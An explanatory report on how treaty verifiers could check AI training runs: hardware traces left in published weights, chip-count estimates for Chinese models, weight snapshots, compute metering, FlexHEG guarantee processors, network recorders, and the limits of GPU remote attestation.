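If the weights are public, a verifier can use this method without the developer's cooperation, which most other evidence about training requires. For a closed model, someone would first have to give the verifier access to the weights. But no key or signature protects the trace, and a trace left by accident may not survive once developers know about it.

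### How many chips

Unemployment Labs also estimated how many Blackwell chips each training run needed, though not from the traces. DePue divided the 6ND estimate of training compute by the speed of a Blackwell chip at 35% utilisation, and assumed that the run lasted two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. He also assumed that each model trained on the type of chip that started it.

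| Model | Range (chips) | Best estimate (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000–8,000 | 2,000–3,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750–6,000 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400–6,500 | 1,100–1,650 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250–4,500 | 1,000–1,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200–2,000 | 500–600 |

The best estimates look more precise than they are. K3's is 6,000 chip-months whether the run used 2,000 chips for three months or 3,000 for two, so its spread comes only from the assumed length of the run. The wider ranges better reflect what DePue knows. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. But DeepSeek had also disclosed how much data it used for V3 and, according to Emergent, for the V4 models. DePue had to estimate the token counts for the other companies' models, however.

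The estimates also seem to have changed quickly. The best estimates in the table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. Four days after publication, Antipov gave about 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. He adds that DePue has little confidence in the quantity and cost estimates. At about $70,000 per chip, a price that Unemployment Labs derived from a press report about a data centre in Malaysia, the five clusters would cost more than half a billion dollars. If the developers did most of the training on other hardware, the number of Blackwell chips could be far smaller than any of these estimates.

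### Earlier allegations, and the replies so far

US officials had already accused Moonshot of using Blackwell chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. He published no technical evidence. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. However, Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation.

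DePue's result for K3 supports part of that claim. The 152-core layout fits the GB300, but it fits the GB200 equally well. It also can't confirm that Moonshot bought servers or that any of the chips were in Thailand.

In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China (China Money Network, *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond. The traces in V4 are strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, but they don't help determine whether it used smuggled chips or rented chips remotely, because the traces are equally likely either way.

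Few replies to the November analysis have appeared. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report from 16 November, includes none from Nvidia or the four developers. On the same day, Antipov wrote that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings. DePue has published the checking code and samples of the weights, so a sceptic with access to a B300 could at least repeat the test on V4-Flash. That would be a good check on the claim about starting weights, but it would neither strengthen nor weaken the inference about training.

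### Rounding differences in a model's answers

DePue's AMD test relied on chips from two makers giving slightly different results for the same calculation. Researchers have used such differences to infer the hardware and software platform behind a model from its answers alone.

Two types of chip can calculate slightly different numbers from the same model and input, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps only three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first. AI chips add up very long lists of products in specialised units. Their makers leave details such as the order of addition and the rounding method partly unspecified, so these can vary between types of chip.

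Most of these differences don't change the text a model produces. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and at "temperature zero" it always picks the token with the highest score. A change in the last digit of a score matters only when two tokens are almost tied. The model may then pick a different token on one chip than on another, and the two answers diverge from there. An outsider who has run the same model on several known systems can look for the one whose answers match those of the unknown system.

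By May 2026 researchers could identify the system running a model from prompts and responses alone. They tested systems built from four inference engines (the software that runs a finished model), six ways of computing attention and three hardware devices. They identified every system correctly at temperature zero, and identification was still reliable when the model chose its words partly at random, as chatbots usually do.

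This works only if the differences are consistent. Cankaya tested this in *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* by running models in dozens of set-ups. The differences between set-ups were consistent, and with the settings fixed, the results were identical to the last bit in nearly all cases. Engineers often describe calculations on AI chips as unpredictable, but much of the apparent randomness comes from batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, which changes with demand and alters the order of the additions. If a data centre recorded the batch size, one whole number for each pass through the model, a verifier with the same weights, hardware and software could reproduce an output exactly. Cankaya suggests that such checks could help to monitor untrusted data centres, for instance under a treaty.

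These methods identify the type of chip running a model, which may not be the type that trained it. If Larch trained its model on Hopper chips and a customer runs it on Blackwell, the model's answers will reflect Blackwell's rounding. For an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, the methods would identify the hardware of whichever company hosts it. For a closed model, they could identify the chips the developer uses to serve customers, but those may well differ from the chips it used for training.

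Rounding during training affects the finished weights. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, a 2024 paper on checking training runs, notes that two models trained on different types of GPU can have different weights even with the same data order and random seed. The training chips therefore affect the whole file, not just a few unused rows. But to identify the chips from the weights, a verifier would have to rerun at least part of the training on each candidate chip. That requires the data, the settings and a starting checkpoint, none of which come with the published weights.

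## What could chips record about the training they do?

The Blackwell traces got into the published weights by accident, but a chip could also be designed to keep a record of its work that its owner can't secretly edit. Shavit worked out a design for this in 2023, and later proposals borrow from it or are designed to avoid its weaknesses.

### Weight snapshots

Each chip in a training run updates its slice of the weights at every step, so its memory always holds part of the current model. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (the low-level code that controls the hardware) occasionally records that slice. At every tick of the chip's clock, the firmware has a tiny chance of briefly pausing the chip to copy the slice to storage that the developer controls and compute its hash. The firmware then either keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a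 server that the verifier trusts, in which case the chip can't resume until the server acknowledges it.

The verifier gets only the hash at first. Since the hash commits the developer to that slice, the verifier can ask for the slice itself later.

The interruptions have to come at random moments. If the developer knew the schedule, it could load some other model's weights into memory whenever a snapshot was due. In one of Shavit's examples, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, the 2,000 chips in Larch's declaration would take about 200 snapshots a day and 10,000 over the 50-day run. The chance that a given chip took none would be less than 1%.

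The rate also determines how much the snapshots slow training. Chips that train together work in step, so all of them may have to wait while one takes a snapshot. If each pause lasted a second, 200 a day would take up about 0.2% of Larch's training time. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same rate would mean 10,000 pauses a day, which could take up almost 12% of the training time. Shavit therefore wants the lowest rate that still leaves a snapshot on the chips that inspectors are likely to examine.

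A snapshot can identify a run because a slice contains millions or billions of numbers. Even if each number is rounded to a single bit, a slice of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values, so two unrelated runs won't produce the same value by chance. The value depends almost entirely on the training data, the order of the data, the settings and the random seed.

On its own, though, a snapshot is useless to a verifier. It is a list of numbers from one part of a model of unknown size, and it doesn't show how many other chips took part, how long the run had lasted or what data it used. The developer has to supply that information in a training transcript for each hash. If following the transcript produces weights that match the snapshot, the verifier knows what the chip was working on. The snapshot thus prevents the developer from handing over the transcript of a more acceptable run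 instead.

Total compute also comes from the transcript, and a snapshot proves a breach only if the chip took it after the run passed the limit. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies to runs that reach twice the limit, which leave plenty of time for such snapshots. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the system would reliably catch runs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To catch smaller breaches, a verifier could set the system's threshold at half the legal limit and inspect more chips.

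Existing chips could start taking snapshots after a firmware update, but only if their hardware already rejects unsigned firmware and prevents a return to older versions. A chip without these features might need to be permanently paired with a host processor that has them. Nvidia has used firmware to enforce a limit before, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Snapshots are harder to take because different programs keep the weights in different parts of memory. The developer could declare the location and let the verifier check it later against the program. A more intrusive option is to have a trusted server approve each program before the chip runs it.

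### Counting operations

A meter that counts a chip's operations would be simpler. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and reports that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to meter compute, but Ansari considers it the weakest, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

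A stronger design, by James Petrie, requires a new chip with thousands of small security blocks spread across it. Each block has an allowance that runs down as the chip works. If each block had 40,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would add 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari suspects the blocks would have to be larger to withstand physical attack.

Neither kind of meter shows what the operations were for. Each of Larch's chips would report about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP whether the 2,000 chips had trained one model together or 2,000 small models separately. But no model trained only on those chips could have used more compute than the sum of their readings.

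*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way to tie the FLOP count to a particular model. Each message between chips would carry a list of the chips whose work could have influenced it, with a FLOP figure for each. The receiving chip would merge this list with its own, keeping the higher figure for any chip on both lists.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list with a million entries would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a cluster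 normally exchange.

The final list gives an upper bound on the compute used to produce the model, which a developer can use to show that it stayed below a limit. But the bound fails if the developer can bring in the results of earlier training disguised as data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors vouch for incoming data, or that the system delay it for a set time. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

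The list may also miss work whose results no chip passed on, such as generating synthetic data that was later rejected. The European Commission's guidelines count that work when the data are private, so even an accurate meter could give a lower total than the law requires.

### A second processor beside the accelerator

The counting has to happen where the developer can't interfere with it. Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, in reports for the British research agency ARIA. In their design, a small "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator, and a secure enclosure around both either shows signs of tampering or reacts to it, for example by wiping secret keys.

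The guarantee processor could read the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, counters and power use. It could take snapshots like Shavit's, and it could check the accelerator's arithmetic by redoing a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to be about as powerful as one of the accelerator's many cores so that it can do this. The processor would then sign a short statement, for instance that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, and the details would never leave the enclosure.

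This design could verify more about a training run than any of the others, but it can't show what people do with the results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of searching a computer system for flaws, which involves the same computation whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them.

The slowdown depends on how much data the extra hardware handles. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all the traffic to its memory would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do this work instead. According to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of the cost of passing all of a chip's input and output through a second processor.

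The enclosure may cause more practical problems than the processor. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and for security it should ideally never be opened, but accelerators break down. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate from Meta's published figures that a large cluster has about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, Larch's 2,000 chips would have roughly one failure a day. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators inside each enclosure so that the system can tolerate a few failures.

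FlexHEG could take several forms. Building it into the accelerator would give the best security and access to data, but wouldn't help with existing chips. A firmware update could turn processors already on the chip into guarantee processors. That would be much faster, but it would rely on the chip's existing security, and auditors would struggle to check proprietary hardware.

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option for an outside team is to replace the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. The card already handles traffic between servers, and Amazon fits its own cards to some Nvidia systems. But the card doesn't handle the faster links inside a server. To record what happens there, it would have to read the accelerator's memory, and they warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

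### Recorders on the network

Another option is to leave the chips unmodified and record the data that passes between them. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that intercept this traffic so that a verifier can compare it with the chips' declared use. Some versions would work with existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Taps inside a training cluster would capture a great deal of evidence about the run, but they could not keep all the data. A recent network card carries up to 800 gigabits a second, so 2,000 of them at full speed would produce 200 terabytes every second. A tap would have to keep hashes or random samples instead, and the developer would have to store or recreate the traffic behind any hash that the verifier asked about.

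Cankaya and colleagues place their recorder at the edge of the data centre, where there is much less traffic. Their "Secure Gateway Device" hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the data and must produce any part the verifier requests. If the developer misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random requests would have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting, however much traffic there was.

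This recorder captures only the data that crosses the boundary. An undeclared training run could still take place inside, and the design aims to prevent its results from getting out. The design also assumes a data centre that answers customers' questions. In a training run, data goes in, most of the activity is weeks of computation inside, and a file of weights comes out, so the recorder provides little direct evidence of how much compute the run used. Cankaya and colleagues are also working on taps for the internal network.

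Even at the boundary, the device can't account for everything. A verifier who reruns a model doesn't always get exactly the same answer, because of the rounding differences described earlier, so each token could carry a little hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips answering questions at full capacity, 40 megabits a second could escape, enough to leak a one-terabyte weights file in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage. The design also requires the gateway to be the only way for data to leave the building, which someone would have to ensure by physical monitoring.

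The device delays traffic by tens of milliseconds at most and doesn't touch the links between chips, so it shouldn't slow training. Cankaya and colleagues designed it to fit existing data centres, including those with more than 100,000 accelerators. They have tested it only as a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers, however, have built network hardware that does part of the job at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

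### Telling training from other work

Accelerators also run finished models (inference) and do scientific computing. Shavit conceded that there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or, say, modelling the climate. Until there is, some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Inference is easier to check, because a verifier can compare a snapshot with the weights of the model the developer says the chip was running.

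Software can try to recognise training from signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers have done this with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That may still not be accurate enough if training runs are rare. If one job in 100 is a training run and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds of job, then out of 10,000 jobs it would flag 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six flags would be false alarms. The 95% figure also comes from data centres whose operators had no reason to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against developers who do.

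A more physical approach is to restrict the network. During training, thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data, while groups of chips running a finished model need to send each other little more than tokens. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore considers arranging chips in small "pods" with fast links inside and slow links between them. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the wiring, and the paper estimates this would be feasible within one to two years.

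However, slow links are becoming less of an obstacle to training. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends part of the run generating attempts, which is inference.

### Chips already sold

Most of these records depend on features that chips already in use may lack. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

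*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that on-chip mechanisms can't be added to existing chips unless they already have suitable firmware. Chips without it will therefore leave a gap for as long as they remain useful. Developers are also getting better at combining different types of chip in one training run, so they could supplement new registered chips with old unregistered ones without the regulator's knowledge.

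The problem shrinks as new chips replace old ones, but more slowly for rules with a fixed compute threshold. Using Epoch AI's data, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Old chips could still reach a fixed threshold long after that, because it doesn't rise with the frontier. At the pace in Larch's declaration, 2,000 Hopper chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 170 days. Network taps and power sensors might cover such chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether these methods would work in every case.

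### Firmware from a company that one side distrusts

A chip's manufacturer normally writes and signs its firmware. In an agreement between the United States and China, Nvidia, an American company, would have made many of the chips. Chinese developers might worry that the logging code also leaked their secrets or could disable their chips. Chinese inspectors in the United States might worry that Nvidia had helped an American developer by leaving something out of the logs. Shavit recognised that such collusion was possible but didn't solve the problem.

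Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and letting experts take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. The processor would accept new firmware only if enough of the parties, such as several governments, had signed it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running each check on three processors from different manufacturers, so that two could outvote a compromised one.

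These precautions may not be enough against a government that can interfere with chip manufacturing. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single method of checking how chips are designed and made gives sufficient assurance against such an adversary.

Their own gateway is designed so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Each side supplies some of the devices, and optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's devices send. The splitters have no electronics and only divide the light in a fibre. The developer can check that only correct hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that the developer hasn't altered them. This is an advantage over FlexHEG when the two sides are rival states, but the gateway reveals much less of what the chips do.

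### How close any of this is to use

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts the 20 mechanisms into four tiers: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. It has no separate entry for network recorders. The table combines the taxonomy's ratings with published estimates of how long each mechanism would take.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Estimated time needed |
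|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Partly in use |
| Recognising training from power and network signals | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; otherwise near-term | No estimate |
| Limits on the network between pods | Near-term | 1–2 years |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
| Weight snapshots with training transcripts | Requires R&D | No estimate |
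| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | 2–4 years if easy to add to existing systems; 3.7–7.9 years if built into chips |

The research tier is for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. Metering fits this tier because, although the H100 can already count its own operations, nobody has shown a meter that stays accurate when the chip's owner wants to falsify it. Ansari also chose the more cautious rating wherever sources disagreed. The ratings come from a literature review, so they could miss unpublished work inside chip companies.

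Ansari points out that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are among the least developed. Billing records may be enough for a government that regulates cooperative companies at home, but they are much less useful for checking a state that controls its own data centres.

FlexHEG has at least one prototype, but it covers only a small part of the full design: measuring an accelerator's power use in detail. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne proposed a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. A year later, Ansari still placed it in the research tier.

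The longer estimates for FlexHEG and metering include the time it takes new chips to replace old ones, and they count from when manufacturers begin work. If chip companies had started on metering in April 2026, it would be in widespread use between late 2031 and early 2034, based on Ansari's figures. A rule that took effect sooner would have to rely on firmware updates, replacement network cards and recorders outside the chips.

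## What does a signed hardware attestation prove about a training run?

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can already report their identity and firmware on request, and sign the report with a key that the chip's owner is not meant to be able to read. Nvidia built this feature for cloud customers who wanted proof that a rented machine would keep their data secret. Researchers have since extended it to training, so that a signature can also cover a model.

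### How remote attestation works

Engineers call the procedure remote attestation because the verifier can be anywhere. Nvidia has published little about what happens inside the chip, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together from patents, open-source code and intercepted traffic between an H100 and its software. It has five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
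2. When the GPU starts up, it checks the signature on its firmware before running it. It also hashes the firmware and important settings. These hashes are known as measurements, and a report has room for 64 of them.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
4. The GPU puts the challenge and the measurements into a report. It signs the report with a second key, which it derives from the burned-in secret and the firmware measurements.
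5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from that second key up to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for that version of the firmware and driver.

The challenge prevents the owner from resending an old report. The verifier also uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case the machine supplies a fake one.

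### What the report leaves out

According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, this check gives a verifier the hardware model, a unique ID, and the driver and firmware versions. It also shows whether the measurements match, whether secure boot is on, and whether the chip's debugging facilities are off. The result has the same contents for Hopper and Blackwell, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

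A signed attestation is good evidence of the chip's type and of which individual chip signed it. Nvidia's release notes list different firmware versions for the H800 and the H100, so an attestation should also distinguish between these two, which the traces in published weights cannot do.

But the list has no entry for the program, the data, the number of operations or the chip's location. A GPU that spent 50 days training Larch's model could produce the same report as one that spent them forecasting the weather. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that the check typically happens only once, at start-up. The owner can also leave the chip's protected mode off for other jobs.

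Protected mode also can't simply sign a count of operations, because the GPU disables its performance counters in this mode. The counters could leak information about the protected work. The easiest way to measure compute is therefore unavailable in the mode that could best authenticate the measurement.

### From a machine to a model

To cover training, the signature must also cover the software and the data. This requires a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. On a server, it is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system running in memory that the processor encrypts with keys unavailable to the rest of the machine. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor hashes the virtual machine's software at launch. Later, it can sign that hash together with a short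 piece of data the software supplies.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses that short piece of data to describe a training run. The prototype runs on Intel TDX and a single Nvidia H100. If Larch used it, the protected software would load and hash the training data, the settings, the model's design and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). It would train the model on the GPU and hash the finished weights. It would then have the processor sign all these hashes, along with the GPU's report and the verifier's challenge.

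Anyone who downloads Larch's model can hash the file and compare the digest with the signed one. A match means the attested software made the file on a genuine H100, using the attested data and settings. Attesting only the chip does not link a run to a model.

The data took the most work. A large training set may not fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk that the owner controls, and the owner could supply one version for hashing and another for training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment training reads it. Since training reads records in random order, hashing them as a sequence would give a different result each time. PAL\*M instead turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

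H = h(d₁) × h(d₂) × … × h(dₙ) mod q

Here h(d₁) is the number for the first record, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q, a fixed prime number more than 600 digits long. If three records gave 3, 5 and 7, the product would be 105 in any order. Replacing the 7 with an 8 would change the product to 120. The software hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so the disk also can't return record 9 when the training code requests record 4.

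Chantasantitam and colleagues measured how much time attestation takes by training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for about seven hours. Measurement and signing added 0.014% to the running time when the data was in protected memory, and took up 5.6% of it when the data was on disk. Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the model, so the share falls as models grow. It was 1.4% for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At the same rate, hashing DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens in records of 1,024 tokens would take about 10,000 hours of processor time, which is small compared with the 2.66 million GPU-hours of training. These figures exclude any slowdown from the protected environment itself, because the comparison runs also used one.

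### What the developer has to show

PAL\*M keeps the data and weights secret, since the verifier receives only hashes. But a hash is informative only to a verifier that knows what it should be. For the training software, this means that someone the verifier trusts must have read the code. Otherwise the processor could be signing the output of a program that misreports what it did.

The signed record also contains no figure for total compute. A verifier could calculate one with the 6ND formula, but only if Larch disclosed the model's design, the amount of data and the number of passes through it, and the verifier confirmed that these matched the hashes. Larch would not have to show anyone the text of the training data.

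Signed records can form a chain. The record for each later stage, such as fine-tuning, includes the hash of the weights that stage started from, so a verifier can follow the hashes back to the first run. If that run started from random weights generated inside the protected environment, the chain accounts for all the training that went into the final weights file. Any further training would change the weights, and the new file would need its own record.

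This completeness is limited because it covers only one file's ancestry. Larch could have secretly trained another model on the same chips with protected mode off, then used it to write the training data for this one. The hash would correctly identify that data but wouldn't show where it came from.

The startup EQTY Lab sells a similar product, described in Morrison's *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*. It signs a record of the data, the code and who ran it, with a stated compute overhead of 10%. In a demonstration with a medical-imaging model, the records listed North Carolina as the location of the computation. The location can't have come from the standard GPU report, which has no entry for it.

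### Identifying a GPU by its memory timing

Many rented GPUs offer their users no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) describes an alternative that needs no built-in key. A customer runs an ordinary program that measures how long each of the GPU's cores takes to fetch data from different parts of memory. The delays depend on the chip's physical layout, so together they form a map of it.

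The map barely changes over time. On an RTX 5090, a consumer card, a typical core's delay varied by 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. The layout of the delays also shows which generation a chip belongs to. An older V100 appears as a single block, while an H200's 132 cores fall into two groups of 66. A B200's 148 cores fall into two groups of 74 because the chip is made of two pieces of silicon. Crossing between them takes another 30 cycles.

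Alpay and Alpay report 100% accuracy in telling individual chips apart, but they compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of cores. They did not test two chips of the same model, relying instead on earlier research to show that such chips can be distinguished. A verifier would need to distinguish chips of the same model to check whether a particular H100 had been replaced by another.

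A GPU's location can also be estimated by timing signals between it and computers at known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds means the GPU is at most 79 kilometres away. In one test, 168 usable measurements placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. Another test, of a GPU in Sofia, used only 30 reference points and could not rule out Reykjavik as the location. The host can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than physics allows, so a short delay is evidence that the GPU is near, but a long delay does not show that it is far away.

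This method suits a customer who suspects that a cloud company has supplied the wrong GPU. It is weaker against an owner who controls all the software on the machine, because no hardware key signs the measurements. Alpay and Alpay accept that chipmakers' attestation is stronger where it exists. The table compares the evidence each method gives for the five claims.

| Claim | GPU report alone | PAL\*M record | Timing and network measurements |
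|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Yes | Yes | Generation of chip |
| Particular chips | Yes | Yes | Untested between chips of the same model |
| Location | No | No | Within 44 km and 270 km in two tests |
| Total compute | No | Only if the developer discloses the inputs | No |
| Identity | No | Yes | No |
| Completeness | No | Only for one file's ancestry | No |

### When the prover owns the machine

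Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated proof tool, to check that a dishonest host can't forge or replay PAL\*M's records. In their model, the host controls the disk, the network and all the software outside the protected environment. But the proof assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described, and it excludes physical attacks. Duddu, in *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, adds that the same project also assumes the manufacturer is trustworthy and the attestation keys have not leaked.

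SecurityWeek reported that researchers published physical attacks in 2025 that defeated attestation on current Intel and AMD server hardware. This also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on those processors.

Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel repeats this position in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said the same in an October 2025 bulletin and does not plan any countermeasures. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat these environments are supposed to protect against.

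For a cloud customer, the makers' position is defensible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that designers built these environments to resist software attacks and accepted weaker physical protection in return for speed. The customer can judge separately whether the cloud company guards its buildings. In training verification, however, the prover has access to the building. Larch would own the servers, employ the technicians and have months alone with the machines.

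A signature made with a leaked key passes every check in the five steps, so attestation by itself gives a verifier little chance of noticing the fraud. Nvidia can revoke the key's certificate, but only after someone discovers the leak. The probability of catching a cheater, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor, therefore has to come from something other than the signature.

Most proposed remedies are physical. FlexHEG's tamper-evident enclosures would help if inspectors came to check them. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to confirm that approved firmware stays in place, including randomly timed attestation requests that the chip must answer quickly, a hardware counter that records firmware changes, and electricity meters outside the chip that show continuous operation. These measures would make tampering riskier, but they give up much of the original appeal of attestation,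 which was avoiding site visits.

### From one server to thousands

PAL\*M's prototype has one GPU. Larch's 2,000 chips would fill 250 servers of eight GPUs each, and the largest clusters are far bigger.

Part of the problem is that protection slows training. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, compared the same eight B200 GPUs with protection on and off. Running a finished model was only about 1–3% slower with a good configuration, but training was 10–13% slower, entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt the messages they exchanged. That would stretch a 50-day run to about 56 days. They did not measure traffic between servers, which a large run also depends on.

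On older Hopper servers with eight GPUs, the multi-GPU mode avoids some of this overhead by leaving the fast links between GPUs unencrypted, according to Nvidia. The verifier can still check every GPU and switch in the server, and Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* includes a check that they are connected as expected.

Combining hundreds of signed reports into one claim about a model is harder. PAL\*M's method of hashing data helps, because each server can hash its own share and the verifier can multiply the results. But every server also adjusts its weights using results from the others, so one server outside the protected system can affect the whole model even if every other server's report is accurate. Each server therefore has to confirm that the servers it exchanges results with are attested too. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training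 to future work.

Hardware failures would add to the work, because each restart would need new reports and a hash of the checkpoint it resumed from. At the estimated rate of one failure a day for a cluster of Larch's size, technicians would replace parts and restart the run dozens of times. Genuine GPUs can also fail attestation, so a failed check would not prove that a developer had cheated. According to an Nvidia advisory, the company's own repairs to faulty memory changed the measurements of some Hopper chips, which then failed attestation under older drivers.

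Nvidia is trying to make the protected unit larger. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends protection across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which VentureBeat describes as a first. Larch's cluster would need 28 such racks. In a talk that June, the Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented the company's approach to linking several machines and listed open problems. Manufacturers implement attestation inconsistently, standards for deciding what to accept have gaps, and it is difficult to bind components together so that another device can't be substituted for one of them.

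*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes training a large model inside a protected environment as impractical, and notes that many accelerators lack good support for one. In its system, training instead runs at normal speed on ordinary hardware and leaves a cryptographic record, and a protected environment later recomputes selected parts.

### Trusting the chipmaker

Every certificate in the chain leads back to Nvidia. The company also writes the firmware, publishes the measurements that count as correct and runs the service that lists revoked keys. Intel's attestation service relies on Nvidia's to check a processor and GPU together, and Intel says such a request returns an error if Nvidia's service is down.

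Outsiders can't easily examine the attestation hardware they are trusting. Gu and colleagues found that an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents differ on which processor on the chip performs attestation, and they could not determine from outside which was right. They point out that the answer doesn't affect security if both processors are trustworthy, but a rival government would want to know which processor it was relying on.

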